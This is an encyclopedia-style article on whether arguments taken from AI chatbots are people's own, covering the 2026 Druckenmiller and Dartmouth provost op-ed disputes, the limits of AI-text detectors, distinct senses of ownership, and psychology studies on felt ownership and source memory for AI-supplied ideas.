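# Human autonomy and ownership of AI-generated reasoning

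## What does it mean for an argument to be one's own?

Ownership of AI-generated reasoning concerns whether, and in what sense, an argument that someone takes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the view it supports, is their own. Psychologists study this by asking people whether work they did with an AI feels like theirs, and by testing what they remember about where it came from. Philosophers approach it through older questions about autonomy, or self-government, and about what it takes to hold a belief for a reason. People have always borrowed arguments from teachers, newspapers and friends, but chatbots have changed how they get them. A chatbot answers typed questions in fluent prose using a language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue it. When asked whether a city should charge drivers, a chatbot will return a conclusion within seconds,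 with reasons fitted to the question and no human author who might claim them.

### Two disputed opinion articles

On 24 August 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening to hold down government bond yields. Readers soon noticed phrasing typical of chatbots, and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result of 100 percent from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. When a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it the next day, he replied, "Of course I used AI", according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He compared it to using a calculator for maths, denied that AI had written "the whole thing", and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my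 message."

The Journal backed Druckenmiller. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the question was whether an article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it, and that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion." The paper never told the article's readers about the AI, Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Some newsroom staff and the paper's union did raise concerns, according to LoGiurato (2026) in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*. Gigot's test was about where the argument came from, but he answered it mainly by vouching for what Druckenmiller believes.

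Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist, was provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College when, on 9 August, The Washington Post published his column about students who cheat with AI. Later that month, the Semafor article *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the results of running 310 guest articles from three national newspapers through Pangram, an AI detector. Ten scored at least 80 percent AI, and Schnell's scored 100 percent. Schnell replied that he had written the essay "based on my own thinking" and had then used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software".

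The college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then tested more of his work and found a median score of 96 percent across his 2026 publications (*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026). Schnell replied by email, "I develop ideas and arguments, conduct the research, evaluate the evidence and sources". He said that the structure, the drafts and the final decisions on the text were also his. Pangram scored that email 100 percent as well. According to The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), Schnell explained that he had drafted the email himself and then adopted several rewordings from an AI tool, and that he was "fully responsible for any text under my signature."

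Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, convened a committee of five, which read emails and the logs of Schnell's college account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and did not use AI detectors. The logs show that he used Claude for more than copyediting. For one chemistry paper, he asked it to write a referee's report, correct the manuscript files and computer code, and look for "any scientific issue" that would stop him submitting. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had broken the disclosure rules of the chemistry journal and of the Post, and that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use". The committee's record was partial, because it reviewed only selected writings and Schnell did not hand over the logs of his personal accounts. He resigned on 28 October. "This was his decision," Beilock wrote in Dartmouth College's *An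 Update on the Provost Review* (2026). Palmer noted in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) that a no-confidence vote had been scheduled for less than two weeks later.

Beilock had asked the committee how Schnell used AI, whether he followed publishers' rules and college policy, and whether he was honest about it. She did not ask whose ideas the articles contained. So the findings against him would stand even if his defence were entirely true.

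### What a detector can and cannot settle

Pangram's scores, which drove both stories, are estimates. The company claims a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, but University of Chicago researchers testing it in classrooms warn teachers that it can mark human work as AI and AI work as human. The meaning of the score has also shifted. In *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, published on the company's site, Spero (2025) explained that a score of 99 percent expresses confidence that AI produced some portion of a passage, whereas Albergotti describes the 2026 score as the share of the text that is AI-generated. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people who write in a second language. Both men admitted using AI, but these problems leave doubt about how much they used.

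Even a perfect AI-text detector would only show who worded the text. Earlier in August the Financial Times ran a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, and later added a note that AI had condensed a longer draft, against the newspaper's code. A column like that can read entirely as machine prose even though every claim in it is the professor's. People also take whole arguments from chatbots and retell them in their own words, which no detector will ever catch.

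### What the AI may have supplied

*Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) reduces both defences to the claim that a machine wrote the words but the ideas were the author's, though Druckenmiller said only that the message was his. *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* (Hendershott, 2026) defends Schnell by similarly contrasting "outsourcing thought" with "refining expression".

Hendershott's two categories are too few to describe what an AI can contribute. It can supply a conclusion, such as that the Treasury should leave bond yields alone, or the argument, meaning the reasons and the order in which they lead to the conclusion. It can also supply the wording, and it can make judgement calls, which are choices between defensible options that the evidence does not settle, such as which cost to count, which objection to answer, or which example to put first. Schnell's phrase "refine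 a few arguments" fits neither of Hendershott's categories. It could mean that ChatGPT changed the wording by smoothing a sentence, or that it changed the argument by dropping a weak premise or conceding a point to the other side. Schnell would have had to compare the versions closely to know which had happened. Even condensing a draft, as in Hausmann's case, involves judgement calls about what the reader doesn't need.

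Judgement calls are the easiest of these to overlook. Requarth observes that each task on Schnell's list, from evaluating evidence to deciding what appears, involves dozens of them, and that when someone works with an AI from an early stage, the AI can influence every one. A person can reject many suggestions, as Druckenmiller did, and still be choosing among options that the AI proposed.

### What "mine" can mean

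The word "mine" is as ambiguous as the word "ideas". Someone who says that an argument is theirs could mean at least seven different things.

Provenance is where an idea, argument or wording came from. Chat logs can help establish it, and nothing the person later feels or does will change it.

Felt ownership is the sense that something is "mine", while felt authorship is the sense of having produced it. These feelings should be distinguished from each other and from provenance. Members of a choir can feel that a hymn is theirs without thinking they composed it, and a speechwriter can remember writing every line of a speech but feel no attachment to it.

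A person endorses a view or an argument when they accept it on reflection and stand behind it. "It's my message" is most naturally a claim of endorsement, and so is Gigot's talk of a genuine opinion. Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether endorsement is enough to make a view a person's own or whether it also matters how they came to hold it.

A person understands an argument, in the sense used here, if they grasp how its reasons support its conclusion and can explain that reasoning and apply it to new cases. People endorse many things they do not understand in this sense, such as a doctor's advice, and doing so is often sensible.

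A person is answerable for a claim if they are the right person to ask for the reasons behind it and can give them. Someone can meet the first condition without the second. A minister who reads out a civil servant's brief, for example, is the right person to question but may have nothing to add. When Schnell took full responsibility for any text under his signature, he accepted that he could be asked for the reasons behind it. Anyone can accept this by saying so, but saying so does not make a person able to give the reasons.

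Declared authorship is what a person tells others about who produced a work, for example by signing it. What a person declares by signing depends on convention. Nover quotes the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal, who pointed out that long before AI, prominent people were publishing articles "entirely written by some underling" with little controversy. The Post's confirmation rule requires guest writers to declare more than they would with a byline alone. Whether such rules divide credit and blame fairly is a separate question.

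### Ana and the city-centre charge

An invented case makes it easier to see how far these senses can diverge. Ana's city is considering a charge for driving into the centre, and she is undecided. One evening she asks a chatbot whether the city should introduce it. The answer has five steps:

1. Each car that enters the centre at a busy hour slows everyone else down, and its driver does not pay for that delay.
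2. People do more of a thing when others bear part of the cost, so more cars come in than would come if drivers paid for the delay they cause.
3. A charge close to the cost of the delay would lead the drivers with the least need to be there to come at another hour, or by bus.
4. The city can spend the money on better buses, which poorer residents use most, so the charge need not leave them worse off.
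5. The city should therefore introduce the charge.

Ana reads this twice, thinks it over and agrees. A week later, she presents "my case for the charge" at a public meeting, mostly in her own words and without mentioning the chatbot.

| Sense of "mine" | Is the argument Ana's? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | No, apart from most of the wording | The chatbot produced the conclusion, the steps and the choices behind them |
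| Felt ownership | Unknown | Someone would have to ask her |
| Felt authorship | Unknown, and perhaps not the same answer | She may feel that the case is hers and still remember clearly that she did not devise it |
| Endorsement | Yes | She thought about it and stands behind it |
| Understanding | Undecided | She can repeat the steps, but nobody has given her a new case |
| Answerability | Yes, up to a point | The meeting can question her, and she has reasons to give |
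| Declared authorship | Yes | She called it her case |

Ana's answer to a single question from the audience could reveal a good deal about her understanding. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether the charge should also apply on Sunday mornings, when the roads are empty, which the chatbot's answer did not mention. If Ana can only repeat the five steps, she has not grasped how the reasons work, but she has if she sees that the first step fails when there is no delay and that her argument therefore gives no reason to charge anyone at that hour.

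The argument also contains judgement calls that Ana may never have noticed. The harm it is based on is lost time, which leaves out air pollution and the shopkeeper's trade. Its measure of fairness is how poorer residents do as a group, which overlooks the night-shift cleaner who drives because no bus runs at four in the morning. Either choice could have been different and the argument still defensible. Ana accepted these choices when she accepted the five steps, but it is doubtful whether she endorsed them, since it is hard to reflect on an option one has not seen.

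The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. A neighbour who worked out the same argument unaided twenty years ago may since have forgotten how it goes and may now oppose the charge. The argument is his by provenance, but he does not endorse it and could not answer for it.

### How psychologists measure felt ownership

The table leaves Ana's feelings blank because only she can report them. Psychologists have a standard way of asking about such feelings, which comes from the study of workplaces. In *Toward a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (2001), Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks tried to explain why employees come to feel that a job or a company is theirs when it legally belongs to someone else. Their term for felt ownership is psychological ownership, which they defined as the state in which a person feels as though a thing or a piece of it is "theirs".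 The thing can be immaterial, such as an idea.

On their account, the feeling arises in three ways. The first is control. The more a person can use a thing, change it and decide what happens to it, the more it comes to feel like part of them. The second is intimate knowledge, such as a gardener gains by tending someone else's garden for years. The third is investment of the self, in which people put time, effort and thought into a thing and so come to see themselves in it. Each can produce the feeling by itself, and together they should make it stronger.

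*Psychological Ownership and Feelings of Possession* (Linn Van Dyne and Jon Pierce, 2004) measures feelings of ownership with a short questionnaire. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "This is MY organization" and "I feel a very high degree of personal ownership for this organization", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing with one item, "It is hard for me to think about this organization as MINE", indicates less ownership, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 8 before averaging. The same statements could be used with "argument" in place of "organization". If Ana gave the first two a 6 and a 5 and the reversed one a 3, the 3 would become a 5, and her score would be (6 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 5.3 out of 7.

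That 5.3 can be interpreted in more than one way. Ana might circle a 6 for "This is MY argument" because it feels like a possession, because she believes it, or because she thinks she came up with it. The scale was designed to measure the first, but its wording does little to exclude the other two. Researchers who want to measure felt authorship need a separate item, such as "I came up with this argument".

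The theory of Pierce, Kostova and Dirks predicts that Ana's score should be higher on the morning after the meeting than on the night she first read the chatbot's answer. That first night, she had put in almost no work, and typing one question had given her little control over the content. She then spent a week going over the steps, put them in her own words and defended them in front of her neighbours, which increased her knowledge of the argument and her investment in it. None of the three routes requires her to have come up with it, so her score can rise even though the argument's origin is the same on both days.

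## Do people feel that work written with AI is theirs?

Since at least 2022, researchers have been asking people whether text they produced with AI, mostly postcards, stories and short essays, feels like their own. Participants usually report less ownership when the AI wrote the first draft, and more when they wrote first or directed the work. Hardly any of these studies separates the reasoning from the prose, so it is harder to say whether the same holds for an argument that someone takes from a chatbot and puts in their own words, as Ana did.

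### The AI ghostwriter effect

In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine they were visiting New York and to produce four postcards to a friend (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one AI card, picked another from a set of three, and could neither choose nor edit the third. They published each card on a blog-style website, where they filled in an empty author field. Afterwards they answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" by marking a line from -50 ("me") to +50 ("AI").

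Participants mostly attributed ownership of GPT-3's cards to the AI. How a card was produced explained about two-thirds of the variation in their answers, after allowing for differences between individuals (partial eta squared = 0.67). Ownership did not differ detectably among the three kinds of AI card, although participants reported more control over the one they had edited. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a small gain in ownership from editing.

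Yet for each kind of AI card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI in the author field, and most of the others gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for people putting their names to text that they think belongs to the AI. Seventeen of the 30 said that labelling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. One called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and others pointed out that people used human ghostwriters long before AI. Half of the participants had a version of GPT-3 trained further on their own writing, but this made no detectable difference to how much ownership they reported.

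In December 2022 the team compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 new participants received two finished cards, one supposedly from an AI and one from a ghostwriter called Sasha. Sasha did not exist and GPT-3 had written every card, so any difference had to come from what participants believed. They claimed slightly more ownership of the card they thought an AI had written (d = 0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). Draxler and colleagues infer that people see the AI more as a tool than as a co-author. Some participants also felt they should be considerate of a human writer, and one wrote, "We don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

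Far more people credited the AI this time. It now appeared in a list of possible authors, and 71 of the 96 named it. The list probably helped, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November, and AI writing was suddenly in the news.

Slightly more people credited the human ghostwriter (79) than the AI (71). The paper calls the difference highly significant and reports a test statistic (McNemar's chi-squared) of 31.92, but those totals cannot produce it. The test divides (b − c)² by (b + c), where b is the number of people who credited only the human and c is the number who credited only the AI. Here b − c is 8, so b + c must be at least 8, and the statistic can be at most 64/8 = 8. The evidence that people credit an AI less readily than a person is therefore much weaker than the paper suggests. The evidence for the ghostwriter effect itself is stronger, though the size of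 the effect clearly depends on how one asks for the author's name.

### Help with planning, drafting and revising

GPT-3 wrote whole postcards, so the experiment could not show which part of the work matters most to people. *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared AI help at different stages of writing. In the study, 253 people each wrote a short argumentative essay in one of four conditions. One group had no AI. A second had AI help with planning, then wrote the essay themselves. A third wrote an outline, had the AI turn it into a full draft, and revised that draft. The fourth planned and drafted alone and had AI suggestions only when revising. Participants then rated the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine" and estimated how much of the text and of the ideas had come from the AI.

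*From Planning to Revision* found that AI help at any stage lowered writers' sense of ownership. Help with planning lowered it only a little, help with revising somewhat more, and help with drafting the most, by 1.65 points on the rating scale. But essays drafted with AI help had the highest average quality, at 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 to 5.85 for the other three groups.

AI drafts reduced people's sense of ownership so much partly because they supplied so much of the text. Participants who received a draft credited the AI with 57 percent of the final text, compared with between 10 and 24 percent in the other two AI groups. The commentary *Write the bad first draft yourself* reports that they changed the AI's draft more than other participants changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained. Participants who received planning help often ignored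 the AI's suggestions. Their small loss of ownership may be due more to how little they took from the AI than to the kind of help it gave.

Participants in the third group had decided what to argue in their outlines before the AI wrote anything. Surprisingly, they still credited it with 27 percent of the ideas, significantly more than in the planning group, where the AI was used only to supply ideas.

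An outline leaves much of the thinking undone. Suppose Ana had written "charge drivers, less traffic, spend the money on buses". Whoever turned that into an essay would have to explain why a charge reduces traffic, choose an example, and decide whether to mention the night-shift cleaner. These are judgement calls, and some add reasons missing from the outline. One participant in the study wrote, "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not."

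But the 27 percent is the participants' own estimate, and they often found it hard to separate ideas from wording in the AI's fluent prose. Some may not have recognised their own points once the AI had reworded them. Comparing each outline with its draft, reason by reason, would show how much the AI had added. The essays were also only 200 to 300 words long, and the writers had no personal stake in them.

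Another experiment suggests that people lose much less of their sense of ownership if they write a draft before using AI. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, gave 269 professionals short, work-related writing tasks. The participants came from human resources, communications and management, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. Some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted the AI's answer, and some wrote their own draft and then used AI to refine it. Copying and pasting lowered felt ownership by 20 percent compared with working without AI, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The people who drafted first reported about as much ownership as those who worked without AI.

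*PeerPen* (2026) studied people who used an AI writing aid to answer posts in an online mental-health support group. One user described the work as "about a 50-50 effort" and felt most secure in it when they wrote first and the AI strengthened the reply. Another felt reduced to editing the AI's text and wanted the AI to edit theirs instead. *PeerPen* concludes that who contributes first matters more than how much each contributes. That conclusion rests on a few remarks, and the two factors are hard to separate because whoever drafts first usually supplies most of the words.

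### Leading the work and approving it

Ratings give little idea of why people feel as they do. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one whose result felt like theirs and one whose result didn't. They collected answers in August 2026, largely through their own professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. About 80 percent were white, and nearly two-thirds of those who reported how often they used AI used it many times a day.

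When respondents explained the difference between their two tasks, many talked about who had been in charge. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote about a result that did not feel like theirs. An artisan who had twice used AI to diagnose a car problem felt the diagnosis was their own when they had steered the search, but not when the AI simply gave the answer. This comparison is more informative than most because the person and the kind of task were the same both times. A few people found that bad output increased their sense of ownership. One said this was "because AI failed so horribly", which had made it clear what they wanted instead.

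Respondents could also feel that work was theirs when they had the idea but lacked the skill to carry it out. A technology executive who cannot draw had used AI to turn their own novels into graphic novels, and felt "the same as if I would have hired a human artist". Asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42 percent of respondents answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like theirs and 63 percent for the one that did not. Part of this gap probably comes from which tasks people care about. The tasks that did not feel like theirs were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which people knew how to do but would rather not do.

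But people disowned results they did not understand. One respondent, left with a codebase they could not follow, wrote, "I don't even feel responsible for it." Another could not call an output "mine" because they did not know enough about the topic to judge it. The case of the graphic novels differs because someone who cannot draw can still see whether a picture matches what they had in mind, while someone who cannot read code has no such check. Wei and colleagues suggest testing whether people feel ownership of work beyond their skills mainly when they can judge it well.

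The survey's wording may have encouraged some of these explanations. Before describing each task, respondents read an instruction to think about "how much you shaped the task direction" and how independently they had worked. Many then mentioned direction. The survey is good evidence of how people make sense of their feelings, but much weaker evidence that leading a task makes people feel ownership.

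What people declare about a text is a poor guide to how they feel about it. Wei and colleagues found that people's pride in the result was only loosely related to how comfortable they were telling others they had used AI. One respondent, whose thinking AI had helped to clarify, would still be careful about saying so: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Others feared that a simple "AI-generated" label would erase what they had contributed. In Draxler and colleagues' second experiment, people's answers about who should own a card only weakly predicted whether they credited the AI (a rank correlation of 0.24).

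### What the ratings measure

Polimetla, Gero and Glassman (2026) complain in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* that studies of work with AI often use the word "ownership" without defining it, or leave participants to decide what it means. The experiments described here support this complaint. Draxler and colleagues asked to whom a text *should* belong, which is as much about entitlement as feeling. Their scale also made participants divide the text between themselves and the AI, so nobody could answer that it belonged fully to both or to neither.

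Gero and colleagues' item, "truly mine", is closer to Van Dyne and Pierce's questionnaire and is ambiguous in the same way. A participant who has just watched an AI write most of an essay may disagree with the statement simply because the AI did most of the writing, and still feel attached to the essay. The low scores for AI-drafted essays probably reflect both weak feelings of ownership and accurate reports of who wrote what.

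Writers mean several things by "ownership". Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 creative writers who had tried an AI co-writing system, and distinguished ownership based on style, concepts and effort. A person who takes an argument from a chatbot and spends a week rewording it would have a good claim to ownership based on style and effort but little claim based on concepts, a difference that an average rating would hide.

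Participants also know the study is about AI. Draxler and colleagues told people which ghostwriter had supposedly written each card, and everyone who took Wei and colleagues' survey had come to talk about AI. Outside a study, nobody reminds people where a text came from just before asking how they feel about it. Ana's neighbours did not ask her, and a week had passed. Laboratory scores may therefore understate how much ownership people feel in ordinary life.

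*When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution* (Treuillier and Lalanne, 2026) used CoAuthor, a set of recorded writing sessions with an AI, to examine how well writers knew what they had contributed. Those who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their own authorship, while those who used it less were more accurate. Gero and colleagues found that people's sense of ownership falls on average as the AI contributes more, but the people who rely on it most may be the least able to judge how much it contributed.

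Despite these faults, ownership ratings do seem to capture something that affects what people do. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment described in *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people either wrote personal goals from their own reflections or retyped goals that an AI had written from the same reflections. The AI's goals were much better. Two weeks later, 73 percent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 percent of those who retyped the AI's. Differences in felt ownership, which the researchers measured before anyone could act, accounted for about a third of the effect.

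### What carries over to arguments

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the only one of these experiments that compares arguments with another kind of writing. Its 379 participants wrote 200 to 250 words, either a story or an essay on a claim, such as that the government should tax junk food more heavily. Some wrote alone. Others wrote the text themselves and could have ChatGPT polish it, under a hidden instruction not to add anything new. For the rest, ChatGPT wrote a first draft from the topic alone, so participants writing essays started with a position and reasons that ChatGPT had supplied.

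Participants rated the statement "I feel ownership over the final article" from 1 to 5. For both essays and stories, those who started from ChatGPT's version reported less ownership than those who wrote alone (p < 0.001). Polishing made no detectable difference. With essays, people who started from ChatGPT's version were also less proud of the result and less willing to take responsibility if it proved misleading.

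However, participants chose whether to write alone for $3 or with AI for an amount that the researchers varied between $1.50 and $4.50, so the groups were not random. People who care little whether an essay is their own may be more likely to accept an AI draft. Li and colleagues adjusted for pay, background and confidence in writing, but not for how much participants cared about the essay.

ChatGPT's first version also supplied both the argument and its wording, so either could have caused the drop in ownership. Comparing Li and colleagues' result with those of Gero and colleagues makes it easier to see which combinations of argument and wording researchers have tried.

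| | The person wrote the draft | The AI wrote the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **The person planned the argument** | Writing alone: highest ownership in both experiments | Gero and colleagues' drafting group: the largest loss of their three AI groups |
| **The AI supplied or suggested the argument** | Gero and colleagues' planning group: a slight loss, but people often ignored the suggestions | Li and colleagues' essays that began with ChatGPT's version: a clear loss |

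Ana belongs in the bottom left, which has the least evidence. People in Gero and colleagues' planning group wrote their own essays after an AI offered them ideas, but they could ignore those ideas, so they did not necessarily adopt an AI's argument. No experiment covered here had people adopt an AI's reasons, put them in their own words, and then rate their ownership of the argument and the text separately.

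There is reason to expect Ana to feel a good deal of ownership. Some of the reasons people disown AI writing concern only the prose. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents, for example, said that AI-written emails "sounded nothing like me". Ana avoided this problem by using her own words. Another respondent used AI to decide which jobs to aim for in a career change. The AI found patterns in the respondent's experience and choices that the respondent had missed, so it contributed to the reasoning itself, yet this was the task that felt like theirs.

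Other findings suggest the opposite. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports that when writing is mainly meant to explain something, writers see the ideas and the plan as their main contribution, whereas when it depends on style, they care more about control over the sentences. If people judge arguments as they judge explanatory writing, rewording a chatbot's reasons should do little to make those reasons feel like their own. A study of 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada used tasks closer to reasoning, such as planning a salary negotiation or interpreting ambiguous data. Workers who accepted the AI's answers with little change reported a weaker sense of ownership of their ideas, according to *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP. The workers chose how to treat the answers, so those who were already less confident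 in their reasoning may have accepted more of them.

Ana did accept the chatbot's answer as it stood, at least on the first night. This would probably count as learning about a topic, the most common use of AI in Wei and colleagues' survey. Of the respondents who filled in a checklist, 94 percent had used AI that way in the past month. But only a handful of the tasks that people chose to describe as theirs or not theirs involved learning or looking something up. Some explained that they had picked tasks with a clear result to judge. Reading an argument and coming to agree with it leaves no document, and people may seldom ask whose argument it is.

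## Can people tell later which ideas came from the AI?

In most of the ownership experiments, people answered questions soon after they finished writing, while they could still remember what the AI had done. Ana presents her case a week later. To say accurately where it came from, she has to rely on source memory, which is memory for where an idea came from. She could remember all five steps and still be wrong about who thought of them.

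*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of how people remember where information came from. In this account, memories aren't labelled with their origin, so people infer it from other details they remember, such as a voice or a page, the time and place, their mood, or the effort of working something out. For example, if people remember an idea in a colleague's voice, they can infer that it was probably the colleague's. When such details are missing, people rely on vaguer signs, such as how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. A typed answer from a chatbot offers few details, since it has no voice and often appears on the same screen where people do their own writing.

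### Unconscious plagiarism

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people can mistake others' ideas for their own, an error they call cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had students in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each student then tried to recall their own items, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had named. Three-quarters of the students listed at least one of someone else's items as their own, and 70 percent offered at least one old item as new, according to a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg in The Marginalian (2014). These errors occurred in only 3 to 9 percent of cases, however, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

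People also plagiarise unintentionally when their partner is a machine. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had, though the different task may account for that.

Working on improving someone else's idea can make people much more likely to claim it later as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), groups of four students thought up new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Straight afterwards, the students wrote down three ways to improve some of the group's ideas, pictured others, and did not return to the rest. A week later they listed the ideas they believed were theirs, and could leave blanks if they were unsure. They wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 of the ideas they had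 not returned to, compared with about 1.36 from an equally large set they had improved. They also listed an average of 2.37 improved ideas that really were theirs, so more than a third of the improved ideas they listed were another student's. Picturing an idea had no detectable effect.

Perfect and Stark propose that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, and that people later remember the work and take it as a sign that the idea was theirs. Experiments have given little support to other explanations. Students who improved an idea for an older adult claimed it as their own as often as students who improved it for themselves, so personal relevance does not seem to be the cause. In earlier experiments by the same group, telling people that judges had rated an idea highly did not make them more likely to remember it as their own, and offering them money to avoid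 mistakes did not remove the effect. Ana spends her week rewording the chatbot's steps, which is close to what these students did.

People sometimes misremember their own ideas as someone else's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked people who had worked in pairs to recall both their own ideas and their partner's. People put their own ideas on the partner's list more often than the reverse. But in an earlier experiment that Hollins and colleagues describe, people showed the opposite pattern for ideas they had improved.

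### The AI memory gap

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could remember which parts of their work came from a chatbot. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each, in one to three words. Participants thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copied them from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, half of them alone and half with the chatbot, so the idea and the wording of a sentence could come from different sources. One participant, for example, took "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot and wrote their own sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that can withstand storms.

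About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. The original keywords did not appear. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were of each answer. When they came back, fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

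| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea (0–100) | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

When participants had put the AI's idea into their own sentence, they usually said that the idea was theirs. They identified its source correctly 37.7 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Zindulka and colleagues describe this as a 95 percent drop in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 when people work alone to about 0.6 to 1. Using AI also made people slightly less likely to recognise their work at all. They recognised about 98 percent of the sentences they had produced alone and 88 percent of those where the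 AI had supplied both the idea and the wording.

Participants hardly noticed how badly they were doing. When the AI had supplied an idea and they had written the sentence, their confidence about the idea's source averaged 80 out of 100, five points lower than for work they had done alone. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. At the end of the test, they overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

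Perfect and Stark's explanation probably accounts for part of the poor result in mixed work. Expanding an idea takes effort, which people may later mistake for the effort of having the idea. But this does not explain why participants also did poorly when the idea was theirs and the AI had written the sentence. Participants saw only the sentence, so when they thought they knew who had written it, they may have assumed that the idea had the same source. This would explain both results. Based on the figures in the table, someone who always did this would be right about the idea roughly 90 percent of the time when the idea and the sentence came from the same source, and roughly 20 percent of the time when they did not. The real participants did better than that in mixed work, so they must have remembered something about the ideas themselves. Still, 58 percent said that writing style, which is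 a clue only to who wrote the sentence, had sometimes helped them decide.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend that people do both stages alone or both with AI, because a consistent workflow supports memory. If participants were using the shortcut, however, consistency may only have ensured that the shortcut led to the right answer, without improving their memory.

The question about the "underlying idea" was also open to interpretation. The participant who began with "resilient infrastructure" had added most of the content of the final sentence, and could reasonably have felt that the idea was partly theirs. Some wrong answers may reflect this kind of judgement more than a failure of memory.

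### Remembering a source and guessing it

People can give the right answer by guessing, because there are only two answers to choose from. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often participants remembered and how often they guessed. A participant recognises one of their own sentences with probability *d*. If they recognise it, they remember the source of the idea with probability *s*. If they do not remember the source, they guess "with AI" with probability *β*. They wrongly "recognise" a sentence they have never seen with probability *f*.

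For ideas, the estimates were *d* = 0.86, *s* = 0.39 and *β* = 0.43. The probability that someone recognises a sentence and correctly says that its idea came from the AI is then

*d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *β*] = 0.86 × [0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43] ≈ 0.56.

For one of the participant's own ideas, the correct guess is "on my own", so 1 − *β*, or 0.57, replaces *β*, and the result is about 0.63. For 1,000 ideas of each kind, the model gives these numbers:

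| Outcome | 1,000 AI ideas | 1,000 of the participant's own |
|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the sentence | 140 | 140 |
| Remembers the source | 335 | 335 |
| Guesses correctly | 226 | 299 |
| Guesses wrongly | 299 | 226 |

Of the 561 correct answers about the AI's ideas, 226 (40%) were lucky guesses. Participants remembered the source of sentences better (*s* = 0.62), probably because they had the sentences in front of them.

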